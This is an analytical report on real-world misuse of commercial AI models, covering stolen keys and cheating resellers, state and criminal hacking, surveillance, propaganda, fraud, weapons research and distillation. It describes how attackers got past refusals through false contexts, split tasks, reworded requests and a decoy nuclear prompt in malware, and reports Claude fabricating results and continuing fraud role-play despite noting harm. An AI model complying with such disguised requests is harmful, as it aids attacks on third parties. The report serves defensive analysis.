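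Last, a stolen key gives the attacker someone else's identity. The provider records the attacker's requests under the key's owner, often an established business with a long history of harmless use. If the business sends 100,000 requests a day and the attacker adds 200, only 0.2% of the account's traffic is suspicious. The provider also can't suspend the account without cutting off the victim, a paying customer. Businesses that send a user identifier with each request may be easier to protect, because the thief's requests would have a false identifier or none.

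Stolen keys therefore weaken the safeguards that depend on bans. In the earlier example of an attacker who needed 500 accounts to find a jailbreak, keys at $4 each would cost $2,000. A criminal group could afford that, if the keys work and the seller can supply that many. Each ban would also fall on the key's owner rather than the attacker.

But a stolen key does not remove the classifiers or the model's training to refuse. A buyer who wants forbidden help still needs a jailbreak or a convincing lie, unless the key belongs to a customer with looser safeguards. Criminals have noticed this exception. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says every attempt failed.

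### Resellers who cheat their customers

People who buy stolen access can't easily complain when it doesn't work. Anthropic found a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, which it labels GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

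Academic tests suggest that such substitution is common, though the theft may not be. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services scientists had used in 187 research papers, often from countries where the official API is unavailable. Of 24 models sold by three of these resellers, 11 failed an identity check, which compares a model's answers with the typical answers of known models. Some of the supposed GPT-5 answers most resembled those of a small open-weight model. In a trial with known models, the check wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, so error is unlikely to explain all 11 failures.

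Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a medical exam through the official API but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues also found that 15 of the 17 resellers were run by individuals whose identities customers could not verify, and that four had since closed.

The problem persists with newer models. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The answers differed suspiciously from the official ones at seven of the ten cheap resellers, but at only two of the ten that charged the official price or more. These results are uncertain, since seven of the 35 combinations of reseller and model that the researchers retested changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse. A difference in answers also doesn't prove that the reseller swapped the model, because extra instructions or different settings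 could have the same effect.

Charges for extra tokens can also cancel a reseller's discount. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and five of the resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. If the official price is $5 per million tokens and a reseller offers an 80% discount, a 1,000-token request should cost half a cent officially and a tenth of a cent from the reseller. If the reseller bills for 4,200 extra tokens, its charge is slightly above the official one, and with 60,000 it is about twelve times as high. Wu and colleagues could confirm that one reseller actually charged for the extra tokens.

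Substitution also makes jailbreaks less reliable. A criminal may buy a prompt designed for Claude, use it through a reseller that supplies another model, and conclude that the prompt is a fake. A weakly protected substitute may also answer requests that Claude would have refused. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this when they tried published jailbreaks through the resellers. One disguise technique worked noticeably less well on what the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash than on the official model, while some other jailbreaks got more harmful answers from the resellers' models. A buyer's report that "jailbroken Claude" wrote malware is therefore weak evidence about Claude.

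### The Storm-2139 case

The network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 sold stolen access to Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service through which businesses use OpenAI's models, along with software that bypassed the safeguards. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. The providers also gave instructions for making forbidden content. Customers were therefore able to use the stolen access and the software without having to understand how either worked.

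Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the network produced thousands of harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but Microsoft had records of the use of its own service, so they are better evidence that the product worked than a forum advertisement would be. The case provides little evidence about hacking or weapons, where a buyer needs correct instructions rather than just a convincing picture. Three of the users Microsoft traced did not appear to have made any forbidden images, which suggests that some customers only wanted cheap access.

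Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that a judge authorized the company to seize a website central to the scheme. Microsoft argued that the defendants had used a computer in Virginia and web addresses managed by companies there, and the choice of court rested on this rather than on where they lived.

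In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Other suspected members appeared to live in Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

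After the seizure, members of the network speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and several people, some of them suspected members, emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One anonymous sender claimed that a single service in the network had more than 3,500 users, but nobody seems to have confirmed this figure. Other people posted the lawyers' personal details online.

Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases up to June 2026, says that the seizures cut off the group's revenue, but it mentions no arrests and no judgment against the four defendants. It does report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for people connected with two phishing services, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned similar results in this case. The seizures did not end the wider trade, since Anthropic was still finding brokers and resellers of stolen access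 in 2026.

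## What state and non-state actors have done with chatbots

People who buy jailbreaks and stolen access rarely say publicly what they do with them. The companies that run the models can read the prompts, so most of the evidence comes from threat reports by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases come from more than a dozen countries and involve spies, police forces, propagandists, criminals and activists. Few of these users needed a jailbreak that took any skill. Many lied about their purpose, split a task into harmless-looking parts, or asked for work that looked ordinary.

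### Google's reports from 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 Google reported that state-backed users had tried public jailbreak prompts on Gemini without success. But Gemini helped them with ordinary work such as research and debugging, which made them faster but gave them no new abilities.

By November some had found a better approach, which was to invent a harmless reason for their requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. When Gemini declined, the group claimed to be competing in a capture-the-flag contest, in which people practise hacking on systems set up for the purpose. Gemini then supplied information that could help exploit the compromised system, and the group went on to open many of its requests with the same story. An Iranian state-sponsored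 group, often called MuddyWater, also met refusals while developing malware, and tried claiming to be a student with a final university project or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity.

These are false-context jailbreaks, and they took no technical skill. Google notes that the Chinese group's prompts would have been harmless if a real contestant had typed them. It says it has since strengthened Gemini and its classifiers against such requests, so Gemini presumably now refuses some real contestants too.

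MuddyWater's use of Gemini also helped Google disrupt the wider campaign, because the group pasted in a program that contained its control server's address and an encryption key. A group that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not have revealed this information to Google.

The same report covers APT28, a hacking group that Google attributes to the Russian government. In June 2025 APT28 was using malware against Ukraine that queried a language model as it ran. The model, a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen accessed through Hugging Face, wrote commands for collecting documents and system information. The hackers needed no jailbreak because such commands look like routine computer administration. Google thinks they probably used stolen credentials to access the model. Ukraine's computer emergency team also reported the malware.

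The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* says hackers had become more productive at studying targets, deceiving people and writing malware, but it describes no "breakthrough capabilities" among state groups. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, many government-backed groups were by then using AI throughout an attack. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of "industrial-scale" use. It also described groups linked to China and North Korea that told Gemini to play a security expert, so false contexts were still in use.

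The September edition shifted its focus from single prompts to agents. CyberInsider reports that one financially motivated attacker used a team of AI agents to build and launch a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. In the latest edition, published on November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes attackers who increasingly deploy several agents that work together with little supervision. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed groups and criminals are adopting such systems. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) adds that these tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave easily noticed traces.

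"Russian-speaking" describes a language and doesn't establish that a government was involved. Whether the "first" claim holds depends on what counts as fully automated, because Anthropic had already described hacking operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision. Part of the increase across the series may come from looking in more places, since the January 2025 findings concerned Gemini, while later editions also draw on other companies' tools and on investigations of break-ins. The series therefore doesn't show that Gemini became easier to jailbreak.

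### Hacking by governments, criminals and an activist

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and gave it the work in small pieces. Claude then did most of the hands-on hacking against about thirty organizations, while people stepped in at a few decision points. The group got into only a small number of its targets, and Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work.

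By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated worked the same way. Its most extensive case is a Russian espionage operation whose methods and targets match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency, and mail from at least eight organizations, including a national prosecutor's office. They also set up AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and, if so, to rebuild it until it went undetected.

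Anthropic's account of this case doesn't mention any refusals or describe a jailbreak. The operators ran the work through Claude Code, using instructions they had saved in advance. Much of what they asked for, such as registering web addresses, setting up servers and sorting large quantities of email, is also routine work for technical staff. That can only partly explain why Claude complied, because the group also had it run commands on victims' systems. Either the models' safeguards were too weak for this kind of work, or the operators had a way past them that Anthropic chose not to publish.

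A second espionage case is harder to classify as state or non-state. Anthropic traced it to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about fifty organizations. It took student data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

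A model can report many flaws that do not exist, but the group confirmed several of the possible flaws in its own laboratory. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of the material the operators collected matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence, but the company names no government sponsor. The operators could have been contractors, freelancers hoping to sell what they found, or students building a reputation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the search for flaws to the two undergraduates, a simpler account than Anthropic's.

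The activist who used stolen keys, a French speaker, spent a month in the spring of 2026 attacking European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The activist broke into at least 14 of the 42 organizations on their list. The stolen data included party donor and member records, and about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions. The activist combined these with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and published a dark web search service where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted movement. Anthropic describes no jailbreak in this case either, although stolen keys don't remove Claude's refusals.

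A criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Another criminal linked to the group went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

In one Iranian case, the operator used free Claude accounts to develop malware and fake login pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests. The operator also used a simple bypass that required only patience, breaking the projects into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development and spreading them over later, smaller sessions. The safeguards worked less consistently on these pieces, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for them, so the size of the drop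 is unknown.

### What still separates states from everyone else

Anthropic concludes that AI has given criminals and lone activists abilities that only states used to have. Investigators can therefore no longer infer from an attack's sophistication that a government was behind it. The attackers now differ mainly in what they want. The Russian group looked for military secrets, ShinyHunters' associates wanted money, and the activist wanted to expose political opponents.

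One person ran a campaign against 42 organizations and built a searchable database, which would once have taken a team. Anthropic estimates that such campaigns needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but it did not compare them with campaigns by similar attackers who had no AI. The Cambridge study of crime forums found that AI coding tools did little for unskilled users. Anthropic's estimate and the Cambridge finding can both be true, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and the Cambridge researchers read ordinary discussions.

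States also have advantages that chatbots don't provide. The Russian operators reached some targets by breaking into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then matched stolen guest records with data from the guests' devices. Stolen mail from a defence ministry is valuable mainly to someone who can analyse it and act on it. A Chinese programme that OpenAI uncovered involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. AI has probably narrowed the gap between states and other attackers most in writing hacking tools and handling data, and least in money, staff and the ability to use what they steal.

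### Surveillance

Governments and their contractors also used chatbots to watch their own citizens and exiles. In the largest case, a consultant probably based in Bamako, Mali, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires officials to get a court order for certain records, but the consultant had that requirement removed from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished platform runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local model, so the ban only stopped further development.

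Anthropic linked one account to a student at a Chinese police academy who asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but when the user reworded the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. A local Chinese state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked for details such as the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic admits that in one of these cases Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

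Another Chinese user, who spoke no Arabic, used Claude to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur military units. Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived, and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. It refused to help with covert interrogation or to create fake identities on a large scale. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security.

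Two units that Anthropic associates with Iran's security forces used Claude to build tools for a shared database of files on individuals' beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. One tool, a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times, collected users' identities. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people or write propaganda, but it refused few of the requests for software. Refusing requests based on dangerous topics is poorly suited to stopping such work, because a database of dissidents needs much the same code as a database of customers.

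This misuse extended beyond America's adversaries. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The account used Claude to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, group and political leaning. Anthropic found the operation at the pilot stage and has no evidence that S2T used the later stages on real people. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a very similar S2T product, based on a leaked brochure, so the attribution doesn't depend on Anthropic alone.

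### Propaganda

A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to write daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a local FM station. The stories praised Russia and the government and attacked France and the opposition. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored staff articles to help decide whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user kept the criteria but gave them neutral names.

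Claude refused the operation's most dangerous request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator instead attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Anthropic's account does not make clear whether the rewritten version still identified anyone. If it did not, the refusal may have protected people even though the propaganda continued. Anthropic attributes the operation to Politology, an influence organization that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group and later came under Russian foreign intelligence. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner supplied the original tip and independently confirmed who was involved.

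Anthropic rated its influence cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for material confined to one community on one platform, to 6.

| Origin | Aim | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, working in the Central African Republic | Pro-Russian and anti-French broadcasts | Politology | 4 |
| Iran | Propaganda at home and abroad | Three state-aligned institutions | 3 |
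| United Arab Emirates | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN critics | UAE government officials | 3 |
| Bangladesh | Invented news favouring the Awami League | One local operator, with no proof of party involvement | 3 |
| France | About 70 fake news sites for paying clients | LKM Company, an advertising agency | 2 |
| Turkey | Election manipulation in Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company | 2 |
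| Iranian opposition in exile | Impersonation and recruitment inside Iran | People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization | 2 |
| Kenya | Posts posing as grassroots support for the government | An unidentified local operator | 1 |

Chatbots have made propaganda cheap to produce, but distributing it still depends on radio stations, popular accounts or money. The operation with the widest reach had a radio station. The French network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible response. A rating of 3 mainly means that material appeared on several platforms, not that it persuaded anyone. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found no sign of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos.

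OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI thinks the difference was mostly due to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. One group in the report, linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar, used ChatGPT to translate and write material for Rybar's own channels and for other accounts that hid any connection to Rybar.

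In one of OpenAI's cases, a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The wider programme ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own computers. Investigators learned most of what they know about the campaign from the harmless-looking editing requests.

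Other users responded to refusals by negotiating. When Claude identified a document for the Malaysian operation as political defamation, the operator asked for milder wording and kept working towards the same product. This is at most a narrow jailbreak, like the rewritten request from the Chinese police student.

### Fraud

Fraudsters rarely had to get past a refusal, because they needed only translation and pleasant conversation. OpenAI banned accounts, very probably based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency targeting Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and passed the targets on to human workers, who used ChatGPT to write messages demanding increasingly large payments. OpenAI estimates that the scheme was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this on figures in the scammers' own messages, which it could not verify.

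Another group in Cambodia posed as law firms that recover money for fraud victims. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to make fake documents such as a New York bar membership card. The FBI has issued public warnings about the scheme, which are better evidence that it reached people than the scammers' own accounts.

A Chinese app studio used Claude to automate fraud on dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 fake personas run by Claude, chatting with at least 25,000 users on over 20 apps. Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and nothing in a single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to someone they thought was real. In a few of the sampled conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for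 example when a user mentioned a serious illness, but stayed in character. A better classifier for individual messages would do little against this kind of fraud, because a provider has to look at the whole business, including thousands of personas with the same hidden owner.

### Weapons and biology

Anthropic describes six cases connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Most of the users already had relevant expertise and wanted help with software or documents.

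The Yemeni case came closest to producing a physical weapon. A group in the north of the country used Claude Code in place of software engineers on three missile and rocket programmes. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all, because the group hid the purpose of the software and divided the work among sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic has no evidence of a working weapon, but it has evidence that the group had built simulation tools that don't need Claude, so here too the user could keep using its work after being banned.

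Anthropic does not say that the group belonged to the Houthi movement, which controls most of northern Yemen and which the US government designates as a terrorist organization. Of the company cases described here, this one comes closest to a terrorist organization developing weapons with a chatbot. But a single unattributed case, reported by a company rather than a court or government, is weak evidence about terrorist groups, and it does not show whether they use hosted models widely.

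Freelancers in Russia wrote software for a swarm of attack drones meant to choose targets, including people, without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded parts of it onto circuit boards. They claimed to have Russian state funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this and does not consider them a state body. A researcher in China, with apparent links to military institutes, built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The remaining cases were a Chinese proposal for an anti-torpedo system, a Chinese study of foreign microwave weapons, and a Moscow design bureau's purchases of restricted goods through third countries. Anthropic says such purchasing is especially hard to detect because each request for a price or a supplier looks mundane.

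Anthropic describes five biology cases but withholds the countries and institutions. The people involved are working scientists, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The requests came through an unauthorised platform serving dozens of life scientists. Its developer responded to the safeguards by sending the requests Claude would refuse to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

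In another case, a scientist planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but classifiers on stronger models limited the scientist to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these older, weaker models gave mainly clerical help. That judgement reflects well on Anthropic's own classifiers, but it fits what is known of the models' abilities.

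The remaining scientists got what they asked for. One used a reseller to have Opus 5 draft a whole application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, which took about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two others worked on venoms and toxins that can lead to painkillers or poisons. The classifiers were not designed to block that work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

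These cases show that scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service want its models and can get them, but not that anyone was building a biological weapon. Anthropic cites them to argue that only verified users should have access to the most advanced biological help. It has a commercial interest in running verified-access programmes, but the argument is sound for the toxin cases, because no one could have determined the purpose of the work from the text alone.

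### Turning refusals against defenders

A Russia-aligned group has found a way to use AI safeguards without bypassing them. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety*, reports that the security company ESET found a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon in malware used in Ukraine. The request does nothing when the program runs. Security analysts now often ask an AI system to examine suspicious programs, and ESET believes the request is meant to make the system stop before it examines the rest of the program.

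ESET links the malware to UAC-0099, which usually attacks transport and energy companies and has passed targets on to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. Markovic's article doesn't indicate that the trick worked on any particular product, and ESET advises combining AI with other methods of detection. But the attempt shows a drawback of broad safeguards that refusal tests don't measure. If a classifier reacts to dangerous words anywhere in its input, attackers can use those words to disable a defender's tool. Developers could reduce the problem by training models to distinguish a user's request from text the user wants analysed, as they already have to do to resist hostile instructions hidden in web pages.

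### How much the company reports can prove

None of the cases described here depended on a universal jailbreak. This is some evidence that ordinary misuse doesn't require one, but it is weaker than it seems, because a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also avoid the alarms that lead investigators to an account. If 100 operations used clumsy cover stories and 20 used excellent jailbreaks, a company that caught half of the first group but only one in twenty of the second would find 50 clumsy operations and one skilled one. Skilled jailbreakers would make up about 2% of the published cases but 17% of all operations.

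Anthropic says that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse", so the published cases also can't be used to estimate rates of misuse. A longer report may reflect more misuse, more investigators or a lower threshold for publication. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity* takes its title from a quote by John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat group. Hultquist is well placed to judge, but his statement is an assumption that covers groups Google has not observed as well as those it has.

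Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI notes that attackers may use different models at different stages, and the Chinese dating studio used several companies' models for separate jobs. Anthropic can see propaganda while someone is writing it but cannot follow it after publication. Others can check more of what a company says about a break-in, because victims can compare it with their own records, though few have done so publicly.

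Anthropic's estimates of uplift need particular care because its threat report compares AI with no AI, rather than with the other tools an attacker could use. The people behind the chikungunya platform and the campaign against Japan's prime minister continued with other models after refusals. If those models were nearly as good, Claude and ChatGPT added little to what these users could have done without them, even if AI in general helped them a lot.

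Attribution is strongest where somebody outside the company found the same thing. All Eyes on Wagner and Forbidden Stories corroborated the Central African and S2T cases, and Microsoft published its own account of the Russian espionage group's hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026. OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. Many other attributions rest on account records, language and what users said about themselves, none of which outsiders can inspect. Threat reports also cover only activity that breaks a company's rules, so they would omit similar government surveillance done with the provider's permission.

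Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of distillation. This is good news for Fable's safeguards, but the test was short. Fable was publicly available for only about 65 of those 274 days, because it launched in June and was then unavailable for more than two weeks. Attackers with working routines on Opus also had little reason to switch to a model with stricter classifiers, which would explain the absence of misuse whether or not a determined group could have bypassed them. Mythos was open only to selected organizations. Outsiders gained access to it in April, but Anthropic reports no malicious activity on it.

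## Whether access can be limited by country

Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, yet people working for all three countries' security services appear to have used it. A provider can turn away someone who openly signs up from an excluded country, but it is much less successful at stopping an organization that pays an intermediary. Stricter checks also inconvenience honest customers.

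### The tools and their costs

The simplest tool is a list of supported countries. The provider refuses registrations and payments from all other countries and blocks connections from network addresses in them. The restriction applies to everyone in an unsupported country, so if Iran is left off the list, Iranian doctors lose access along with the Revolutionary Guards.

In September 2025 Anthropic added a rule barring companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries, wherever they operate. The rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which would pass a location check, but it also shuts out the subsidiary's local employees. To enforce it, the provider has to find out who owns each company, and owners can hide their involvement. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer MiniMax resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through a shell company with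 no obvious link to MiniMax.

Identity checks are more selective and spare most customers. Anthropic can ask for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. But travellers and people who hide their location for privacy can also look suspicious. Proof of identity also shows only who opened an account, and other people may send requests through that account afterwards.

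Under trusted-access programmes such as Project Glasswing, nobody gets the model unless the provider has approved them. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which only selected organizations can use, while seven Chinese developers distilled its public models. Selecting users therefore seems to protect a model better than a country list does, although outsiders did gain access to Mythos in April. This approach is also the hardest on honest users, because the provider may never notice small security teams and volunteer programmers.

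### Why nationality is harder to check than location

The June order required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. A provider can use a network address to tell at least roughly where a connection comes from, but not to determine the user's citizenship. A Canadian and an American working in the same Seattle office send the same kind of traffic through the same connection.

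Asking every customer for a passport would not be enough to control access within businesses. Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that companies build models into internal tools, sales software and autonomous agents, so a foreign employee or contractor may use a model without logging in to it. The provider would have to rely on each customer to sort its staff by nationality, and an American employer that does this more broadly than the law requires risks a discrimination claim.

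### What investigators see

The most detailed figures on evasion of country limits come from Anthropic's investigation of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation is a good test of these limits because it takes so many requests that a provider has a fair chance of noticing. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its records.

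| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two developers, MiniMax and SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, a method that does not require an account.

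Most of the traffic came through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or keys. Alibaba's accounts used home internet connections to mask their location, disposable email addresses, and virtual payment cards. Most of the 5,380 accounts that carried Moonshot's traffic appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 Moonshot requests through those accounts in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day, which is too few for any per-account limit to catch. At its peak, Alibaba averaged up to about 860 requests per account per day, which is easier to notice, but a busy coding agent might send as many.

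The provider therefore has to link accounts to each other and to an organization. Anthropic tries to do this before banning any of them, so that it can ban a whole network at once. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of that pool was also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Public accusations did not stop the campaigns either. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). The totals for the summer are far larger. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, but these figures are little evidence that bans were working.

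People in excluded countries can even use a model without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, believed that Moonshot's Kimi was analysing surveillance footage of a targeted person. Another was working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry. Neither had any reason to evade Anthropic's country list, and Anthropic could not have checked their identities because it had no accounts in their names.

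### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Five of the six companies are also on Anthropic's list, but the overlap is not fully independent confirmation because the agencies may have relied partly on the American companies' records.

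The advisory says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered this as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state had directed anything.

The alleged conduct included jailbreaks, in a slightly wider sense of the word. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities of using "tens of thousands of proxies and jailbreaking techniques". The September advisory says that DeepSeek got models to set out their internal reasoning despite restrictions on revealing it. Such reasoning is valuable because a student model trained on it learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic describes one developer that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the developer then used the successful ones in a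 larger campaign.

Restrictions on revealing a model's reasoning mainly protect the company's investment, while the safeguards criminals try to defeat protect other people. Much distillation also doesn't require a jailbreak, because ordinary programming questions provide useful training material and there is no reason for a classifier to block them.

According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff then switched to another American company's top model, and used the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Anthropic has an interest in this account, which favours its own product. If the account is right, the content safeguards stopped Z.ai from distilling Fable's hacking abilities after the country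 ban had failed to do so, but Z.ai continued the campaign with other models. GLM-5.3 still became the strongest open-weight model at writing exploits.

Distillation can also make misuse by others easier. A student model does not inherit its teacher's classifiers, and Anthropic's experiments suggest that the student can gain dangerous biology or hacking ability even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects. If the developer then publishes the weights, no country list limits who can use them.

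China rejected the accusations. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the state-run Global Times reported that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson had called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had also defended distillation as standard, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They made no concrete commitments.

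The charge of a double standard has some merit. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that authors, artists and news organizations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission. Distillation itself is not illegal, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms restrict its use to build competing models. The American complaint is stronger about the false identities and stolen cards, which no developer would call standard practice.

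### How much distillation explains

The advisory calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, which also included better engineering, algorithms and data.

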